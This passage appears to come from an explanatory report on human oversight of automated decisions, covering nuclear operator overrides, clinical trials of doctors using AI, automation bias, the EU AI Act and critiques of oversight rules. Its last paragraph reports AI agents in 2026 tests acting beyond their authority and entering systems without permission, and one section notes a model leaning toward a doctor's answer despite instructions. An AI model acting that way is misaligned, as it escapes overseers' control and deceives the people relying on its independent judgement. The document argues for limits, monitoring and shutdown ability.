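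instead of the 0.001 in the original calculation, and the tank overflows about once in 1,200 years. If the level control uses this sensor as well, its failure can start the overflow and disable both safeguards at once. The two safeguards can also share a valve or an operator. Chambers and Pearson give the example of a second, supposedly independent alarm that relies on the same person who is watching the tank fill.

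In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. The gauge had stuck, so the operators' screens showed a steady level and the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but someone had left it in a position where it could not work. The investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling and a common method of assessment, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*.

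A layers-of-protection analysis also covers only the causes that somebody has listed. It gives the operator credit for responding reliably to a particular alarm, but none for dealing with a fault that nobody thought of, so it can't measure the value of an operator's versatility.

### The first half hour

Nuclear designers assume that operators do nothing for a set period after a fault. German rules require automatic systems to keep a reactor safe for 30 minutes without operator action, and British regulators expect about the same. Many American safety analyses have used shorter delays, often ten minutes for actions in the control room.

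Operators need time to diagnose a fault. In THERP's standard curve, the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed a sudden fault is 100 per cent after one minute, 10 per cent after ten minutes, 1 per cent after twenty and 0.1 per cent after thirty. These values are mostly judgement, and the crews at Halden did far worse than the curve when they had two false readings. But it is plausible that people do badly in the first minutes, because many alarms sound at once and the crew has had little practice, a problem Bainbridge warned of in automated plants generally.

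The rule limits what designers can rely on. Operators may still act sooner, and they can do harm by switching off a system that is working correctly.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, so the reactor began to lose cooling water. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate reported that October on what happened next.

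About two minutes after the pumps stopped, emergency pumps started automatically, forcing some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak. But two and a half minutes later an operator switched off one pump and cut back the flow from the other.

The operators had no gauge for the amount of water in the reactor. They judged it from the level in the *pressuriser*, a tank connected to the reactor's pipes, and that level was rising. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The level was rising because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser and water elsewhere was boiling, so steam pushed water into the tank while the reactor was losing water. A light on the control panel also suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the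 signal to close. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

The leak continued until someone closed a backup valve two hours and 22 minutes into the accident. About half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and the commission expected the health effects of what escaped to be very small. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

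By the override test this was a false override, but the commission did not blame careless operators alone. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had warned that the same sequence at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

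### Fukushima Daini

All four reactors at the Fukushima Daini plant shut down automatically when an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011. The tsunami that followed flooded the seawater pumps that removed the reactors' heat, and three of the four lost this cooling. Steam-driven pumps, and later pumps meant for other purposes, kept water over the fuel, but the heat was not being removed from the containment vessels and pressure built up inside them.

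One outside power line still worked, so the control rooms had light and working instruments. Staff walked to the shore to see which pumps they could repair, and sent for new motors and cable. About 200 people then laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable in roughly a day, much of it by hand, from a building that still had power. When pressure in Unit 1 began to rise faster than in Unit 2, the plant's head, Naohiro Masuda, changed the order of the work. Seawater cooling was running again on 14 March at the three reactors that had lost it, and by the next morning all four reactors were in a safe, cold state.

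No automatic system at the plant could have done this. People had to find out what was broken, improvise a new electrical connection and change the plan while they carried it out. The machines were also essential, because they had shut down the reactors and kept the fuel covered in the meantime. The staff's versatility made up for an omission in the design, since engineers could have prepared for the flood by placing the pumps higher or in watertight buildings.

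### Time, information and foresight

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators there cut back the water within five minutes, while the staff at Daini had more than two days. The thirty-minute rule and the recovery of all seven late crews at Halden both seem to fit this contrast. But the core at Three Mile Island was not seriously short of water until more than an hour and a half into the accident, and turning the pumps back up at any point before then would probably have saved it. The operators had time to correct their mistake but continued to misread the plant.

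Better information seems to explain more of the difference. The staff at Daini knew what was wrong, and their main difficulty was the physical work. Operators at Three Mile Island had only trivial physical work to do, but their most important readings were misleading. Fukushima Daiichi, about 12 kilometres from Daini, is a rough check, since the same company ran it and the same tsunami hit it. It lost nearly all its power, including the supply to most of its instruments, and for hours staff wrongly believed that a backup cooling system at Unit 1 was working. Three cores melted. Daiichi also lost much more equipment and had less time, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does show that willingness to improvise was not enough.

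The designers of Three Mile Island had foreseen a leak and built an automatic response to it, so the operators could add little by intervening and risked a great deal. Daini had no automatic response to interfere with, because its designers had not foreseen the loss of so many seawater pumps at once. But a crew cannot always tell which kind of situation it is in. The operators at Three Mile Island thought the automatic system was putting too much water into the reactor, and if they had been right, reducing the flow would have been sensible.

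The two crews also used their authority differently, adding cooling at Daini and removing it at Three Mile Island. Where unnecessary cooling does much less harm than a melted core, a designer can let operators start a safety system at any time but require them to meet a condition before they stop it. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC made such a rule for reactors of the Three Mile Island design. Operators had to leave the emergency water on until the water in the reactor was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point at the current pressure, or until another emergency system had taken over. The Three Mile Island crew that morning had readings of both temperature and pressure, and comparing them would have shown that the water was already boiling.

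## Human reviewers in medicine and in law: whether a person improves the machine's decision

After Three Mile Island, American regulators restricted when operators could stop emergency cooling but not when they could start it. Hospitals, courts and public offices more often use a simpler compromise, in which a machine recommends something and a person decides. The person is supposed to make this safe by accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. To test whether the person improves the decision, researchers have to compare the error rates of the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases, but many trials leave out the machine alone.

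### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each set of X-rays. The MASAI trial tested whether a program could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

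The program gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers, but they decided which women to call back.

The table combines the final results, from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with the detection figures given in a review, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

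| Result | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women with cancer whom screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These are the cancers one would expect a less careful reading to miss. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if it raised this rate by less than 20 per cent. Their best estimate was a 12 per cent reduction, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The whole range was below the 20 per cent limit,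 so AI support counted as no worse, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

The rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of such harmless cancers.

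The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a radiologist with a program can replace two radiologists for most examinations. It doesn't show that the radiologist improves on the program, because no group of women had their X-rays read by the program alone. The arrangement differs from the usual compromise because, before anyone looked at a woman's X-rays, the program had decided how much human attention they would receive.

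### Doctors with a language model

The best-known trial of doctors using a chatbot also tested the chatbot alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

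The trial took place in late 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the doctors had used chatbots less than once a month, if at all. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the doctors wrote poor instructions or ignored good answers.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured arrangement on the same cases with 70 doctors. Each doctor pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own assessment and could then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who wrote down their own answer first scored 75 per cent before consulting the model and 82 per cent afterwards. The model alone scored 87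 per cent according to the paper's results, or 90 according to its abstract. Neither figure is clearly different from the assisted doctors' scores.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the doctor had gone first, the model's opinion seemed to lean towards the doctor's answer, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently. This might be one reason why the doctors who saw the model's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, since a second opinion that copies the first can't correct it.

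Other trials also found gains. In the 2026 study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 65 per cent of consultations without AI and 75 per cent with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that, for radiologists' cases, the format of the advice mattered a great deal. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy by more than chance could explain.

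*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint extended in 2026, reports the trial with the newest model. The researchers adapted real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, and 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six of them. Each doctor worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The score gave more weight to recommendations that could prevent or cause serious harm. Access to AI raised the doctors' scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

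Doctors who used the chatbot sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left out its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the model. So the doctors knew useful things the model had missed, but this did not make up for the good advice they left out. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because Wu and colleagues' automatic grader often marked a step as missing when the plan only implied it. A doctor writing a short plan for a colleague could lose points this way without making a worse decision.

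Wu and colleagues also had AI models review each other's plans. The score improved more when a model from another company checked the plan than when a model checked its own. But the gain depended on a strong model making the final decision, and some combinations scored lower than the best model alone.

### An average over 106 experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 results. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results. However, the combinations beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

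When people were better than the AI at a task, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's advice.

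The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI showed losses on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and apparent gains on creative tasks, such as writing. But only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, and the average gain on them was small enough to be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no clear difference.

This average is slightly biased against the combination, because taking the higher of two scores exaggerates the standard the combination has to meet, especially in small experiments. In nearly all the experiments, the AI advised and a person decided, so other ways of dividing the work might do better. The results do fit what seems to have happened in chess, where human partners stopped improving the engines' play once the engines became much stronger than they were.

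### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong advice, which researchers call *automation bias*, or by rejecting correct advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both in the same doctors. They asked 46 doctors, nearly all qualified dermatologists, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw the answer and cited sources from a program that searches medical texts, and could change their own answers. The table sorts their 736 decisions, and some of its figures are calculated from the paper's counts.

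| Doctor's first answer | Program's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases they had been right and the program wrong, and they accepted its advice in 17 of these. The program's advice was right and could have corrected them in another 171 cases, but they rejected it in 61.

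The program alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors did better with its help than without it, but still worse than the program alone. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the program was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so they fail the override test. These were exam-style questions with one correct answer, though, and a doctor with a real patient can examine the skin and ask questions. The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without seeing the program's.

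When the program was wrong and the doctors had the right answer, their opinion of its cited sources strongly affected whether they kept that answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the program, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that one did. Citations give a reviewer something to check, but a genuine source that seems to support a wrong answer can make the mistake more persuasive.

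A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. These results can't be applied directly to hospitals, because the suggestions were wrong much more often than in real screening and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer.

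A machine can also mislead by failing to point something out. In a small British study that Sánchez cites, ten readers working alone caught a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39 per cent when they had the AI's prompts. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors in AI treatment plans. Omissions are a problem for human review because a doctor can examine a bad recommendation but has to think of a missing one unaided.

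*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Kenyan trial in which clinicians often rejected correct advice. The usual roles were reversed, so the clinician decided first and the machine reviewed the decision. The trial took place in 16 clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the care. For half of the 103 officers, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked their notes in the background and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful.

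Experts examined 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases. The officers followed it fully in about 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 72 per cent.

Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed about equally often in both groups, in 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a trial of 9,691 patients could have missed a small benefit. The tool can still help in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician who said that, without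 it, she would have sent home a child whose illness a specialist later confirmed.

### Unassisted skill after months with AI

Regular use of a machine may also make people worse at the task they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). The centres had introduced a program that highlights possible *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

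Before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The uncertainty range for this six-point fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the decline, if real, was not due to novices failing to learn.

Sánchez treats this as an early warning, not as proof of lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone, and the patients, season or workload may have changed along with the software. Doctors may also have used the program only for certain kinds of patient. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and nobody has shown that it occurs in other specialties.

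Even if the doctors did lose skill, using the program could still be worthwhile. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, a similar program raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, a gain of 14.4 points. Suppose a clinic gets this gain in a share *p* of its examinations and loses 6 points in the rest. It then finds adenomas in more patients overall if

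14.4*p* > 6(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 30 per cent. In a second trial the gain was 8.8 points, which would put the threshold at about 40 per cent. The trials took place in different countries from the Polish study, so the exact thresholds mean little. But a clinic that uses the program for nearly every patient probably gains, while one that uses it occasionally may lose. The loss would matter more if the doctor's main job were to catch the program's mistakes, because that requires the skill that seems to fade.

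### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system operates.

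The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it separately, although the law allows exceptions in policing, border control, migration and asylum. The two checks may fail together, because people comparing the same two similar faces may well make the same mistake.

Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

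Article 14 does not set a minimum share of the machine's errors that overseers must catch. Telling people about automation bias may not prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate mistakes still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The course did not eliminate the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

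### Green's objection

Ben Green objected more broadly to such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. In his view, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and at deciding when to override it. He also argued that the policies make bad systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the developer then escape responsibility for the algorithm's faults, and an official with little control over it takes the blame.

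In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, who objected that a judge had used a secret commercial formula's estimate of his risk of reoffending when sentencing him. The court allowed judges to use the formula, partly because they could disagree with it and would receive written warnings about its limits. It didn't require evidence that the warnings changed how judges used the estimates.

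People who review one case at a time can't detect some faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees a few alerts a week can't work out these error rates. Another widely used program chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. A nurse reviewing a single score would have had no reason to suspect this.

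Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence and decide whether to approve the system. These requirements are demanding but feasible, since Chanda and colleagues measured both kinds of failure with only 46 doctors.

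Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Staff at the child welfare office in Allegheny County caught some faulty scores, and the dermatologists resisted nearly all the wrong answers whose sources looked unconvincing. Sánchez suggests that AI support works best when a doctor can check the output easily, for example by looking again at a highlighted area of an image. Checking a diagnosis, though, can take as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for much of the difference between the screening results and the early chatbot results. Green is still right to demand evidence, because an agency can't tell in advance whether its staff will be able to check the output easily.

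### Accountability, appeals and dignity

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several jobs that a person in an automated system might do. The person may be there to correct errors, but also to justify the decision, take responsibility for it, or protect the dignity of whoever it affects. The scholars complain that lawmakers often require a human without specifying the job, although each job needs different authority, information and training.

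*Accountability* means that somebody must explain a decision and face consequences if it was negligent. A doctor can lose their licence, but there is no comparable penalty for a program. The law has not settled how accountability works when a doctor uses AI. According to Sánchez, a doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

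Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

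*Contestability* means that the person affected can challenge the decision. European data protection law gives people some protection when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. In many such cases they can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't escape the rule by having an employee approve every score.

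The argument from dignity is that people should not have their lives decided by something that cannot understand what the decision means to them. This argument is older than modern AI, and a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automatic profile of their personality. Making the machine more accurate does not answer the objection, but review by a tired official who approves 200 recommendations a day also does little to protect people's dignity.

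These are good reasons to keep people responsible for automated decisions, but they don't always require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A named official can answer for a system's overall record, and an applicant refused a loan can appeal to a person afterwards. Appeals work when a mistake can be undone, but they can't help passengers on a collision course, who need an accurate decision within thirty seconds.

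Even competent machines can need people in charge. In 2026 leading AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had acted beyond their authority during tests and training. Some entered computer systems without permission. These agents were capable, and in several cases their skill made the breach possible, so a low error rate on assigned tasks would not have been a reason to trust them with more freedom. A person who only checks an agent's finished work may discover a breach after the harm is done. Preventing one requires limits on what the agent can reach, monitoring while it works, and somebody who can shut it down.
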